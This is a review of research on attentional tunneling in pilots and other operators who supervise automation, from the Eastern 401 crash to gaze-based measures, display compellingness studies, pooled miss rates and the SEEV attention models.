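# Attentional tunneling in people who supervise automation, and formal methods for detecting it

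## What attentional tunneling is

Attentional tunneling occurs when a person focuses for too long on one display, one explanation of a problem or one goal while something more important goes unattended. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, also call it cognitive tunneling, cognitive fixation or cognitive capture. Much of their evidence comes from aviation, where pilots spend long stretches supervising automatic systems and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what a crew did almost second by second.

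This literature cites the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 more often than any other accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes what happened. On the night of December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York was about to land at Miami when the green light that confirms a locked nose wheel failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer removed the light's lens assembly and jammed it while putting it back. The captain helped him, and twice sent the second officer below the flight deck to look at the gear through an optical sight. About a minute and a half before impact, a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude, but nobody commented. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar and asked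 how things were coming along, and the crew asked to turn back. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft crashed into the Everglades, killing 99 of the 176 people aboard, and two survivors died later. The investigators found no failure in the aircraft before impact except two burned-out bulbs in the gear indicator. They concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes.

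### The 2005 definition

In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens (2005) treated tunneling as one cause of breakdowns in task management, or deciding which task to do when. He defined it as keeping attention on one channel of information, one "diagnostic hypothesis" or one goal for "longer than optimal". How long is optimal depends on what the person can expect to lose by missing events elsewhere, leaving rival explanations unexamined or leaving other tasks undone. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes his definition in full.

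Attention can get stuck on three kinds of things. One is a channel, meaning a source of information such as an instrument, a radio or the view through the windshield. For example, pilots using a head-up display, which projects flight symbols into their line of sight, can respond late to another aircraft on the runway behind the symbols.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe accidents, including Tatarstan Flight 363, in which a pilot pushed the nose down and kept pushing until the aircraft hit the ground. In some cases the pilot kept pushing while a voice alert called "terrain" for as long as ten seconds. People in aviation call this channelized attention. The pilots had probably lost their sense of which way was up, so attention is only part of the explanation.

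Eastern 401 is best understood as a case of fixation on a goal. The crew used many sources of information, all to find out whether the nose wheel was down. They looked at a lens, peered down a sight tube and talked to a maintenance specialist in the jump seat. A detector that measured only long stares at one spot might have classified them as busy and alert.

The definition contains a duration but no number of seconds, because the optimum varies with the situation. Leaving a task has a price of its own. Switching attention takes several tenths of a second even in simple laboratory tasks, and according to *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, it cost pilots more than a second when they moved between subtasks in supervising two simulated drones. The chapter takes from a model by Freed four quantities that ought to govern the decision to switch:

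- urgency, the slack left before it is too late to start (a four-minute task due in five minutes has one minute of slack)
- importance, the cost of not doing the task at all
- duration, since a long task, once begun, gets in the way of others
- the cost of the switch itself

Nobody seems to have fully tested how closely people follow this prescription. It does show, though, that judging whether someone stayed on an absorbing task "longer than optimal" requires comparing that task with the other one.

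How long a person can safely look away also depends on the physics of the unwatched system. A large aircraft in still air can be left unwatched for longer than a light aircraft in turbulence. A helicopter or a bicycle is unstable, so it drifts off course even when nothing disturbs it. In an experiment, researchers have to express these factors as a number, such as the maximum delay allowed before a participant notices an event.

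The word "expected" leaves open whose expectation counts. The Eastern crew seem to have believed that the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, so spending a few minutes on a light bulb seemed to carry little risk. In fact the autopilot had probably stopped holding altitude, and the neglect was disastrous. A strict reader could say that the crew's choice was close to reasonable given what they believed, and that the error lay in the belief. But the NTSB held that good practice and company training require one pilot to monitor the flight at all times, whatever the autopilot is doing. That amounts to setting the expected cost of neglect by the risk that the automation has failed or changed state. This reading is more useful for detecting tunneling from outside, because an observer has no access to the crew's beliefs.

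Other definitions do not refer to an optimum. In *Visual Displays and Cognitive Tunneling*, Thomas and Wickens (2001) used the term for a tendency to focus on certain areas of a display to the exclusion of information outside them. A 2025 dissertation, *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects*, describes it as fixation on one task or channel that results in the neglect of others. Both definitions are easier to apply than the 2005 one, but they also cover a good deal of ordinary concentration, some of which is appropriate to the situation.

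Staying on one task while another waits is not always tunneling. Someone dialing a long telephone number just heard on an answering machine sensibly finishes before turning to a colleague, because an interruption would make them forget the digits. A pilot flying an approach may likewise let a weather message wait. Iani and Wickens (2007), in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, found that a flying task withstood that sort of interruption, as a higher-priority task should. Even the work on the nose gear light need not have been tunneling, because what matters in a crew is whether anybody is covering the neglected task. If the captain had told one pilot to watch the instruments, the other could have spent the same four minutes on the lens without harm.

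Iani and Wickens also warn against the circular reasoning of calling a task compelling because people resist leaving it, then explaining their resistance by how compelling the task is. Explanations that rely on tunneling can be circular in the same way. According to the 2025 dissertation, the two most common behavioral measures of tunneling are whether a person misses a rare event and whether their performance on other tasks gets worse, both of which capture neglect. If the missed event is the only evidence that someone was tunneling, tunneling cannot also explain why they missed it.

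### Causes, results and lookalikes

Writers often confuse tunneling with several better-known failures of attention that overlap with it, some of which it produces. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) defines inattentional blindness as the failure to notice a clearly viewable but unexpected visual event while attention is elsewhere. Tunneling often causes this blindness, but either can occur without the other. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half of them failed to notice events such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. They were not tunneling in Wickens's sense, because they were doing what the experimenters had asked and lost nothing by it. A pilot can also tunnel for minutes without missing anything if no unexpected event occurs.

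Inattentional deafness is the counterpart in hearing. Begault and colleagues cite experiments by Macdonald and Lavie in which people missed an unexpected sound more often when their visual task was harder. The Eastern chime looks like an example. The investigators concluded that the crew did not hear it, although the only direct evidence is that nobody on the cockpit recording mentioned it. Change blindness, the failure to spot a small difference in a complex scene, can also result from tunneling, but a pilot whose scan is well spread may still miss one changed digit.

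Automation complacency is one cause of attentional tunneling. An operator who has seen a system work a thousand times checks it too seldom, which leaves more attention for other things. Wickens listed complacency among the conditions that create tunneling, along with head-up displays, compelling three-dimensional displays and fault management. Complacency can also occur without tunneling, since a complacent operator may not be focused on anything in particular. Stress and fatigue can cause tunneling too, because both tend to narrow attention to the cues that seem central.

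Being out of the loop, which means having lost track of what an automated system is doing, is more often a result of attentional tunneling than a cause. The Eastern crew fell out of the loop when the autopilot changed its behavior without their knowing. People can also fall out of the loop without fixating on anything, after hours of uneventful monitoring. Being out of the loop can prolong a fixation, because someone who does not know that anything has changed has little reason to look elsewhere.

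In attentional tunneling, a person attends to the job but to too small a part of it. Mind wandering is different because attention leaves the job. Casner and Schooler, whose work Mumaw and Billman summarize, found that pilots who are monitoring sometimes think about something else, such as a vacation or a family matter. They may do this even while looking at the right instrument.

Perseveration, a term from neuropsychology, means repeating an action or applying a rule after it has stopped fitting the situation. It describes what people do, whereas tunneling describes what they attend to. Tunneling on a hypothesis or a goal can lead to perseveration, and the Tatarstan pilot's nose-down inputs may show both. But each can occur without the other. A person can hear every alarm and still repeat the same useless action, or tunnel on a screen without touching anything.

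People in the field sometimes also classify the opposite error, leaving a task and failing to return to it, as bad task management. In 1991 a controller in Los Angeles placed an aircraft on an active runway, turned to other items and never came back to it, and another aircraft landed on top of it. Psychologists call this a lapse of prospective memory, the memory for things one intends to do later.

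### What automation changes

A pilot flying by hand has to keep looking at the altimeter to hold an altitude. An autopilot holds the altitude whether or not anyone looks, so checking the altimeter becomes a separate task that usually reveals no problem. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and their performance on tasks that demand sustained attention can decline within 15 minutes. In 1973, the NTSB observed that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and that they monitor the instruments less as more pressing tasks in the cockpit draw their attention away.

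Automation can also change what it is doing without much of a signal. On Eastern 401, an L-1011, a pilot could cancel the autopilot's altitude hold by pressing on the control wheel with a force of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two pitch computers was active. The autopilot then stayed on in a lesser mode, control wheel steering, which held the nose at its current angle and responded to light pressure on the wheel. The engagement lever did not move, and the warning for a disconnected autopilot could stay dark. The normal signs of the change were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing from two panels.

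The flight recorder registered a slight downward bump 288 seconds before impact, at about the time the captain was speaking to the second officer. The investigators thought he might have leaned on the wheel as he turned. The aircraft first lost 100 feet, which the crew corrected only after about 30 seconds. A series of reductions in engine power began 160 seconds before impact. The Board believed that one or both pilots had made them deliberately, most probably to reduce airspeed while watching only the airspeed indicator. The reductions would have been harmless with altitude hold working, but in control wheel steering they made the aircraft descend. The crew did not know how little force was needed to change the aircraft's attitude in that mode, and they had had little chance to find out because the airline had not allowed its pilots to use it.

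A display that looks complete can have a similar effect. In experiments with a three-dimensional "highway in the sky" display on the instrument panel, pilots sometimes missed critical events that were visible through the window but not shown on the display.

But some failures to supervise automation are not tunneling. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put 20 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 scenario in which the autoflight system was in a mode that would not start the planned descent. Four pilots made sure the mode was right in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the indication of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. A device that redirected their gaze would not have helped these nine, because they were already looking in the right place but were either unaware of the mode or did not understand its consequences.

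The broadest evidence on how often attention figures in such events comes from a study of 18 accidents and incidents by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the US industry and government. In each, the crew lost "airplane state awareness", their grasp of basic facts such as airspeed, pitch, bank angle and the state of the autoflight system. Mumaw and Billman write that in all 18 the crew's attention had shifted away from managing the flight path before they lost awareness. The team's own plan for follow-up research reports attention issues in 16 of the 18. The figures may differ because they were counted differently, and the lower one is safer to quote.

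It is not a rate of tunneling, though, because some of the shifts in attention were deliberate, as when a pilot did paperwork, and others came from human limitations such as spatial disorientation. The team's research plan treats channelized attention, confirmation bias and startle as separate problems. We also can't infer from 18 bad outcomes how often attention leaves the flight path on flights that end normally, which is probably very often.

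The initial analysis and a later one by Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2019), in *Factors that Influenced Airplane State Awareness Accidents and Incidents*, also found causes that have nothing directly to do with attention:

- impairment of the crew
- the airline's safety culture
- poor crew coordination
- ineffective alerts
- inappropriate control actions
- poor understanding of the autoflight system
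- invalid source data, including loss of air data

A perfect detector of tunneling would leave most of that list untouched.

### Gaze terms and two meanings of "formal"

Much of the work on detection starts from the eyes. An eye tracker records where a person is looking many times a second. Researchers divide the scene into areas of interest, marked regions such as the altimeter, the engine display or the windshield, and assign each gaze sample to one of them. The eye does not glide over a scene. It pauses, which is a fixation, and then jumps, which is a saccade. A dwell is the whole visit to one area of interest and may contain several fixations. Suppose a pilot looks at the altimeter, pauses on the current altitude, pauses again on the selected altitude beside it, and then jumps to the nose gear light. That makes two fixations, one dwell and one transition between areas. (Usage varies,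 and some authors write "fixation dwell time" for the length of a single fixation.)

Gaze data can measure both excessive attention to one channel and neglect of the others, at least for visual channels. Percent dwell time is the share of a task that a person spends looking at one area. Mumaw and Billman use "neglect latency" for the time between fixations on a given area. This measure is more closely tied to the harm, since going a long time without checking the altimeter is dangerous wherever the person was looking instead. Gaze gives only indirect evidence about hypotheses and goals, because they have no location on the screen.

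"Formal" detection has two meanings in this field. In the 2014 paper that gave the subject its name, it means a classifier with explicit inputs and outputs. The inputs are measurements, such as gaze transitions per minute, and the output is whether the person is tunneling. A computer fits the classification rule to examples that an experimenter has already labeled.

In computer science, "formal" more often refers to mathematical logic. An analyst using formal methods in this sense writes a condition in an exact language, for example that after altitude hold switches off, the pilot must look at the altimeter before the aircraft loses 200 feet. A program then checks the record of events against that condition. Suitable languages include temporal logic, which expresses statements about the order of events, and Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions for systems in which several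 things happen at once.

A trained classifier estimates a person's state of mind from outward signs and can be wrong about people unlike those in its training data. A logical check correctly detects whether someone neglected the altimeter, provided the records are accurate, but it does not show why. The cause could be tunneling, mind wandering or a trip below the flight deck to look at the nose wheel.

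## Which displays and tasks hold attention, and which events go unseen

Anyone assessing a system for attentional tunneling should first identify the displays and tasks that tend to hold an operator's attention, and the events that the operator would then miss. Most of the evidence comes from flight simulators. In a typical experiment, pilots fly the same route with one of two displays until an unannounced event occurs, such as a vehicle entering the runway, and the researchers count how many pilots notice it.

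### What "compelling" means

Pilots and engineers often describe a display that holds attention as compelling. *Display Compellingness* (Wickens and Yeh, 2018), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines compellingness as a property that attracts attention to a display at the expense of other displays and tasks. The review lists five physical features that might make a display compelling: realism, motion, color, an immersive three-dimensional view, and a head-up location.

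Some displays should be compelling. An alert has to attract attention to be useful, and a pilot in cloud, who cannot see the horizon, should spend a lot of time looking at the main flight instruments.

Wickens and Yeh looked for experiments that compared a compelling display with a plainer one showing the same information and also measured how well the pilot did on another task. They found "surprisingly little research". The evidence is best for head-up displays and three-dimensional views. On the effect of realism, they cite an experiment by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with a higher-resolution weather picture flew for longer into simulated bad weather, even though its data could be 12 minutes old. Wickens and Yeh treat a bad decision based on one source as a possible sign of tunneling. But these pilots may have trusted the picture too much, which is a different problem from looking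 at it for too long.

Yeh and colleagues had crews taxi in low visibility with an electronic map. When the map included a moving symbol for their own aircraft, captains looked at the map much more and looked outside less. But they taxied just as well and were no worse at responding when the symbol unexpectedly failed. They may have looked at the map more only because the symbol was useful, so a long time spent looking at one display is not enough to establish tunneling.

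Wickens and Yeh proposed a scale for pilots to rate how compelling a display is while using it in a simulator. This would help with the circular reasoning that Iani and Wickens warned about, because researchers could collect the ratings before finding out whether the display made anyone miss anything. However, pilots may not be good judges of what captures their attention.

### Head-up displays

Concern about head-up displays goes back to a 1980 NASA simulator study by Fischer, Haines and Price. Pilots were more likely to miss a runway incursion when they flew with the display than without it, although the researchers did not test the difference statistically. Fadden, Ververs and Wickens later pooled 22 studies comparing head-up with head-down displays. According to Wickens and Yeh, pilots performed better across all tasks combined with head-up displays, because they did not have to keep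 moving their eyes between the panel and the windshield. They were slightly worse at noticing discrete events, but only during landing, and this difference was statistically reliable only for unexpected events.

A pilot using a head-up display can miss things on the runway even while looking straight at it through the symbols. One explanation is that people attend to objects as well as to places. The symbols move together while the scene slides past behind them, so the visual system groups them into a single object, separate from the world outside. A pilot who attends to that object takes in less of the scene.

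Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, found support for this account. Elements that moved together formed a perceptual object, and this grouping was enough to sustain object-based attention. The effect also depended on how people chose to focus. The researchers described it as mainly inhibitory, working more by suppressing what lies outside the attended object than by enhancing what belongs to it.

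If this account is right, symbols that move with the things they represent, such as an outline drawn around the real runway, should group with the scene instead of separating from it. Wickens and Yeh report that these "scene-linked" symbols reduce the problem but do not remove it. The account would also make tunneling hard to detect, because an eye tracker cannot easily distinguish a pilot who is looking at the symbols from one who is looking through them at the runway.

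Bright symbols on a head-up display can hide a faint aircraft behind them, and a pilot who misses the aircraft for that reason is not tunneling. To check for this, an assessor can tell pilots where the aircraft is and ask whether they can see it through the symbols.

Wickens and Yeh believe that the advantages of head-up displays far outweigh these costs. They suggest dealing with the costs mostly through training.

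### Synthetic vision and the highway in the sky

A synthetic vision display shows a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead, which pilots can use when they cannot see outside. Designers often add a "highway in the sky", or tunnel, a series of boxes marking the path the aircraft should follow. Pilots fly more accurately with the highway. In the experiment by Iani and Wickens, pilots with a highway strayed from the path by an average of 15 meters, compared with 203 meters for pilots who followed written commands.

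Seven experiments that Wickens and Alexander summarized in 2009 provide most of the evidence that pilots miss more outside events when they fly with synthetic vision and a highway display. Pilots flew a training simulator with a wide outside view and occasionally met a hazard, such as a blimp or an unmanned aircraft, that no navigation display showed. Those with synthetic vision and a highway missed 52 percent of these hazards, while those with conventional instruments missed 28 percent. Thomas and Wickens tracked pilots' eyes in one of the experiments, published in 2004, and their data suggested that pilots missed more outside events with the highway because they spent more of their time looking at the panel.

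Wickens and Yeh emphasize that this cost applies only to hazards that the cockpit displays do not show. Most other aircraft would appear on a separate traffic display.

Iani and Wickens tested whether a highway also makes pilots harder to interrupt, and found that it made them easier to interrupt. Forty instrument-rated pilots, with an average of 430 hours' experience, each flew three curved approaches in conditions that required flying by instruments. Half had the highway, and the other half had the same terrain picture with heading and altitude commands on a text panel.

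On the last approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short path to the runway and a longer detour. The storm posed either a serious or a minor threat to the short path, and an air traffic controller also told some pilots about it. There were eight combinations of conditions, with five pilots in each.

When asked afterward, 60 percent of the pilots with the highway said they had noticed the storm change direction, compared with 20 percent of the others. Among pilots who did not hear from the controller, the figures were 40 percent and zero. When the storm was severe, pilots with the highway also drifted further off course just after the change, which suggests that they had turned some of their attention to the storm. But they did not clearly make better decisions. Whether pilots took the detour depended more on the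 controller's message than on the display.

Iani and Wickens think a highway may hold attention but also makes flying easier, which leaves more attention for other things. The second effect may have been stronger here because watching the weather was part of the job and the weather map was in a corner of the same display. In the experiments with blimps, the hazard was a complete surprise and visible only through the window.

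These results conflict less than they seem to. A highway display seems risky mainly when a surprising event is visible only outside. It may help pilots notice nearby displayed information that they know they should monitor. The evidence for this benefit is still fairly weak, because each combination had five pilots and noticing was measured by what they remembered.

### Aiming with a helmet-mounted display

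A head-up display is fixed to the aircraft, while a helmet-mounted display moves with the pilot's head, so a pilot can aim its symbols at a target. *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether aiming takes attention away from flying. Eighteen pilots with a military background flew a simulator in featureless gray cloud, where a projected horizon line was the only guide to the aircraft's roll angle. They had to keep the wings level against disturbances while turning their heads to keep a moving cross inside a circle.

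The large circle was 30 degrees across, the field of view of a current fighter helmet. The small circle was 1.5 degrees, which is typical of weapon aiming. Pilots also flew without any aiming task. Halfway through each run, the aircraft began to roll steadily to one side, too gently for a pilot in a real aircraft to feel.

When the pilots were not aiming, the aircraft rolled an average of 11 degrees from level before they brought it under control, compared with 18 degrees with the small circle. Some pilots also made the roll worse by steering the wrong way. Six of the 18 did this at least once when not aiming, 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one. The result for the large circle is more surprising, because the task needed little effort and the pilots kept the cross inside the circle almost all the time.

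Van der Burg and colleagues conclude that aiming can cause attentional tunneling, but their results could also reflect ordinary interference between two tasks. The pilots were told to give both tasks equal priority, so attending to the cross was not a mistake. The steady roll happened in all six runs and was no longer very surprising after the first. The researchers also suggest that the pilots may have steered the wrong way because they had to turn their heads with the target but move the stick against the roll, and confused the two directions.

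Some runs also added more than 50 symbols to the display. Pilots found this clutter annoying, but it did not significantly affect their flying or aiming. The cross may have been easy to follow because it moved differently from everything else. An assessor should not assume that the display people complain about most is the one that will make them miss something.

### Difficulty, faults and automation

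The task, as well as the display, may cause attentional tunneling. In 2004, Iani and Wickens concluded from earlier work that a compelling task can keep people from noticing that they should switch to another, even when it is only moderately complex. The 2025 dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* compared the effects of a compelling display and a difficult task. Participants used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that simulates several cockpit tasks at once. The display was either compelling or not, and the task was either easy or made difficult by instability. A rare event occurred at the end of the session.

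Difficulty had more influence than compellingness. Performance on the competing tasks and response to the rare event were both worst when the two were combined, so assessing displays only in easy conditions could miss problems. The ranking of the two causes is less certain, because it depends on how strongly an experimenter varies each of them. For example, a two-dimensional display on a desktop computer may be much less compelling than a highway through mountains. A difficult task can also leave too little capacity for other tasks even when attention isn't stuck on it.

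Managing a fault, which Wickens listed as a cause of tunneling, is often both difficult and absorbing, but it is hard to put a number on the risk. A good test would present the same unexpected event to pilots who were working on a fault and to pilots who were not. The pooled studies discussed below do not make that comparison. (An experiment in the next section comes close, with a robot whose battery runs low while its operator is busy.)

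Automation can also lead people to miss events by giving them too little to do. Kennedy analyzed data from NASA's Langley Research Center on 60 people, none of them commercial pilots, who took part in a simulated landing at Louisville. One group of 20 had full automation and only monitored the path and speed. Another 20 steered while the computer controlled the speed, and the last 20 controlled both. About ten seconds before touchdown, an orange and white truck drove onto the runway at the point where the aircraft was due to land. The simulation stopped just before the aircraft would have hit the truck, and participants then reported on a questionnaire whether they had seen anything on the runway.

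| Condition | Missed the truck | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 12 of 20 | 25 |
| Partial automation | 4 of 20 | 35 |
| Manual control | 8 of 20 | 40 |

Misses differed by a statistically reliable amount only between full and partial automation, and workload only between full automation and manual control. The data therefore do not establish that partial automation is better than flying by hand. The group with the least work missed the truck most often, which suggests that minimizing workload is not a safe way to prevent misses.

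Kennedy had expected this pattern because she thought people with full automation would become complacent or let their minds wander, while those with manual control would be too busy. Someone who missed the truck while flying by hand may well have been tunneling on the controls or the path, but someone who missed it with full automation may only have been complacent. An assessor needs to separate these cases because a detector designed to find intense concentration on one area could miss someone who is barely paying attention.

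Automation and realism can also worsen each other's risks. In a non-aviation experiment by Yeh and Wickens, described in their 2018 review, more realistic terrain made people rely more on automated danger cues, even though the cues were not entirely reliable.

### How often pilots miss rare events

In several papers, Wickens has raised a statistical problem with experiments that use surprising events. An event can truly surprise a pilot only once, so each pilot provides a single observation, a hit or a miss. Suppose ten pilots use each of two displays, and five miss the event with one display while two miss it with the other. Even if the displays were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. A small experiment can therefore fail to detect a real difference, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the displays are equally safe.

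One response is to pool the results of many studies, as a group working for NASA did to help predict the safety of NextGen, a program to modernize US air traffic. The group's three 2009 papers count the studies differently. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a journal article, identified 34 suitable studies and used 25 for its main comparisons. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper, counted 35 suitable studies. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) used the 26 papers that reported miss rates.

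The researchers combined studies by dividing the total number of misses by the total number of events. If pilots missed one of five events in one study and 30 of 50 in another, the pooled result would be 31 out of 55. This gives large studies more weight, which makes sense when a small study might have only eight pilots, but a few large studies can then dominate a comparison.

Overall, pilots missed 32 percent of events. Hooey and colleagues note that all of the events were clearly visible and that a pilot who expected them and looked in the right place could certainly have detected them. The journal article calls an event a "black swan" if it was the first or only unexpected event that a pilot met, and a "gray swan" if the pilot had already met another. It gives these miss rates:

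| Events included | Condition | Missed | Comparison condition | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | First surprise | 50% | Later event | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | First surprise | 41% | Later event | 41% |
| Later events | Inside the cockpit | 41% | Outside the window | 23% |
| First surprises outside | With highway display | 55% | Without | 33% |
| Outside the window | With head-up display | 36% | Without | 27% |
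| Inside the cockpit | With head-up display | 46% | Without | 51% |

Pilots' expectations made a large difference to whether they noticed events outside the window, but no difference for events inside the cockpit. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring their expectations from real flying into the simulator. They are used to faults on the instrument panel, so the first warning light surprises them less than the first truck on a runway. For events inside the cockpit, the small advantage of having a head-up display could easily be due to chance.

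Miss rates also varied by phase of flight. They were 20 percent during taxi, 39 percent during approach, and 47 percent in cruise. The rate during departure was 50 percent, but that figure came from a single study of eight pilots.

Hooey and colleagues also looked at how pilots handled mistaken instructions from air traffic control. Pilots missed the mistake 69 percent of the time when the instruction came only as datalink text, and 38 percent of the time when they also heard it by voice. The gap was wider for instructions that were inappropriate but possible, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway. These misses may reflect a failure to question instructions more than tunneling, but an assessor would still want to know about them.

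The conference paper states that pilots missed 55 percent of events outside the window and 19 percent of those inside the cockpit, whereas the journal article and Hooey and colleagues both report 29 percent outside and 39 percent inside. The 29 and 39 percent figures are the better ones to use, because both of these sources report them and they fit the conference paper's own conclusion, which refers to a general advantage for events in the forward view. The conference paper also gives a lower miss rate for first surprises without a highway display, 26 percent instead of 33.

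All of these rates need caution because the comparisons were not controlled experiments, and the groups of studies could differ in many ways. For example, some of the studies without a head-up display used a highway display instead, and none used both. Wickens and colleagues also accepted results at a 10 percent significance level rather than the usual 5 percent, to avoid missing real effects in a small set of studies. Many participants were flying alone, and a second pilot might have noticed some of the events.

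A 32 percent miss rate in simulators also should not be read as the proportion of real emergencies that pilots never notice. Wickens and colleagues originally planned to include accident reports, but in nearly all of the relevant ones the pilots eventually noticed the problem. The important measure was how long they took, which was very difficult to determine from flight recorders without video or eye tracking.

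### The SEEV model of where people look

Past miss rates are of limited help with a display that nobody has used yet. Wickens and his colleagues developed a model called SEEV to predict where people will look. Its name comes from salience, effort, expectancy and value, and its usual equation is:

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the likelihood that a person will look at area A. The capital letters on the right stand for four properties of that area, and the lowercase letters are the weights on those properties.

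- Salience (S) is how much the area stands out. A flashing red light has high salience.
- Effort (EF) is the work of moving attention there, which increases with distance. It has a minus sign because it discourages looking.
- Expectancy (EX) is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear. Modelers usually estimate it from bandwidth, the rate at which the area changes.
- Value (V) is the importance of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

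The altimeter, for instance, has high value for a pilot near the ground because it is highly relevant to an important task, staying at a safe height. But a pilot who thinks the autopilot is holding altitude will not expect the reading to change, so the model predicts fewer looks at the altimeter.

Modelers can use SEEV to estimate the optimum in Wickens's definition of tunneling. They leave out salience and effort, and calculate how a person would distribute attention if only expectancy and value mattered. Time spent on a display beyond that amount may then count as "longer than optimal". Wickens and Yeh list looking longer than such models prescribe as a sign of tunneling, provided that it leads to neglect of other information.

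However, the equation has no term for how compelling a display is. To represent a highway display, Wickens and colleagues raised the expectancy and value of the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, to 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the highway, they set the indicator's value to 0.3 and its bandwidth to 0.4, and raised the value of the outside view from 0.3 to 0.5.

A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose the pilot looks only at the attitude indicator and the outside view, expectancy and value have equal weight, and salience and effort have no effect. The outside view has a bandwidth of 0.3. Without the highway, the indicator scores 0.7 and the outside view 0.8, so the pilot looks outside 53 percent of the time. With the highway, the scores are 2.0 and 0.6, and the outside share falls to 23 percent.

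This treatment is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model as a standard of good scanning, because giving the highway a very high value makes staring at it look optimal. That value may accurately describe how pilots treat the display, but a standard should use the display's actual value for safety. An assessor needs to decide which of these two values the numbers represent before comparing them with a pilot's behavior.

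SEEV describes average looking well. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance in how pilots divided their looking time between areas in three general aviation studies, and 75 percent in a study with a Boeing 747 simulator. But looking time is averaged over a period of flight, so a pilot with an ordinary average can still look away from the altimeter for a minute when that is dangerous.

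### Predicting what people will notice

N-SEEV extends SEEV, which models where people look, to predict whether they notice an event. A simulated eye moves around a drawing of the cockpit according to SEEV, making two fixations a second. Then an event with its own salience, expectancy and value appears somewhere. The model counts the event as noticed if the eye reaches it within 7.5 seconds, and as missed otherwise. The result varies between runs because the eye may be anywhere when the event begins, so Wickens and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times to obtain a miss rate.

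They tested the model on three comparisons from the pooled studies: first surprises against later events, outside events against inside events, and flying with a highway against flying without one. They set the event's bandwidth to zero for a complete surprise and to 0.2 for a later event.

Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was .73 in the journal article and .72 in the conference paper. All six predictions in the journal article were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and four were within 7. The model correctly predicted the direction of all three effects but underestimated the effect of surprise. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, and that changing a number from 0.2 to zero does not capture this difference. More of the studies of first surprises also used a highway display,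 which would have exaggerated the observed difference.

This is encouraging, but the test is weak. With only six points, a correlation must exceed about .81 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Wickens and colleagues also chose comparisons in which the observed differences were large and reliable. They argue that such differences challenge the model more, but choosing them leaves out the cases in which the model might have predicted an effect that did not exist.

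The 7.5-second limit is another weakness. The researchers say their only firm basis for it was that it gave the best fit to an earlier experiment on noticing flight mode changes and the best correlation with the pooled miss rates. The pooled studies were therefore not a completely independent test.

Wickens and colleagues then predicted miss rates for cockpits that did not yet exist. In one scenario, a pilot flying alone had to monitor a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft. The predicted miss rate for surprising events outside was 52 percent in the journal article and 62 percent in the conference paper. When the pilot also had to deal with an engine failure, it was 83 percent in both papers.

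That last number is an estimate of how much a pilot would miss if dealing with a fault narrowed attention in the way the researchers assumed. They represented the engine failure by narrowing the simulated eye's field of view, so the prediction is not evidence that dealing with a fault causes tunneling.

N-SEEV is probably most useful to an assessor for comparing designs before they are built. Changing a warning's position or a task's workload in the model takes little effort, whereas testing every combination with pilots would be slow, and each pilot can be truly surprised only once. Wickens and colleagues recommend using the model to find the combinations that look dangerous, then testing those with pilots in a simulator.

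## Deciding what counts as tunneling and provoking it in an experiment

Before testing people for attentional tunneling, an experimenter needs a rule for deciding who tunneled. Wickens's definition compares the time a person spent on one thing with the optimal time. Most experimenters use a simpler rule, such as whether the person missed an alarm, which can classify the same person differently. The choice of rule also affects detectors, because researchers train them on the cases it identifies and then judge them by the same rule.

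### An optimal checking interval

In simple cases it is possible to calculate how often someone should look away from a task. The following illustration uses invented numbers. An operator is busy with one task and has to look up now and then to check another channel, where events occasionally arrive. Suppose that:

- events arrive at random, at an average rate of r per second
- each second that an event waits unnoticed costs c
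- each check costs k, mainly in lost progress on the main task

If the operator checks every T seconds, an event waits T/2 seconds on average before the operator finds it. The delays therefore cost rcT/2 per second, and the checks cost k/T per second:

cost per second = rcT/2 + k/T

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives a best interval of

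T = √(2k/(rc))

With one event every 600 seconds, c = 3 and k = 1, the best interval between checks is 20 seconds, which gives a total loss of 0.10 per second. Checking only every 60 seconds raises the loss to about 0.167 per second, or 67 percent more.

Checking every 30 seconds instead of the optimal 20 raises the cost by only 8 percent, and checking every 40 seconds raises it by 25 percent. Taken literally, "longer than optimal" would count someone who waited 21 seconds as tunneling, even though the added cost would be very small, so an experimenter would still have to decide how much extra cost is too much.

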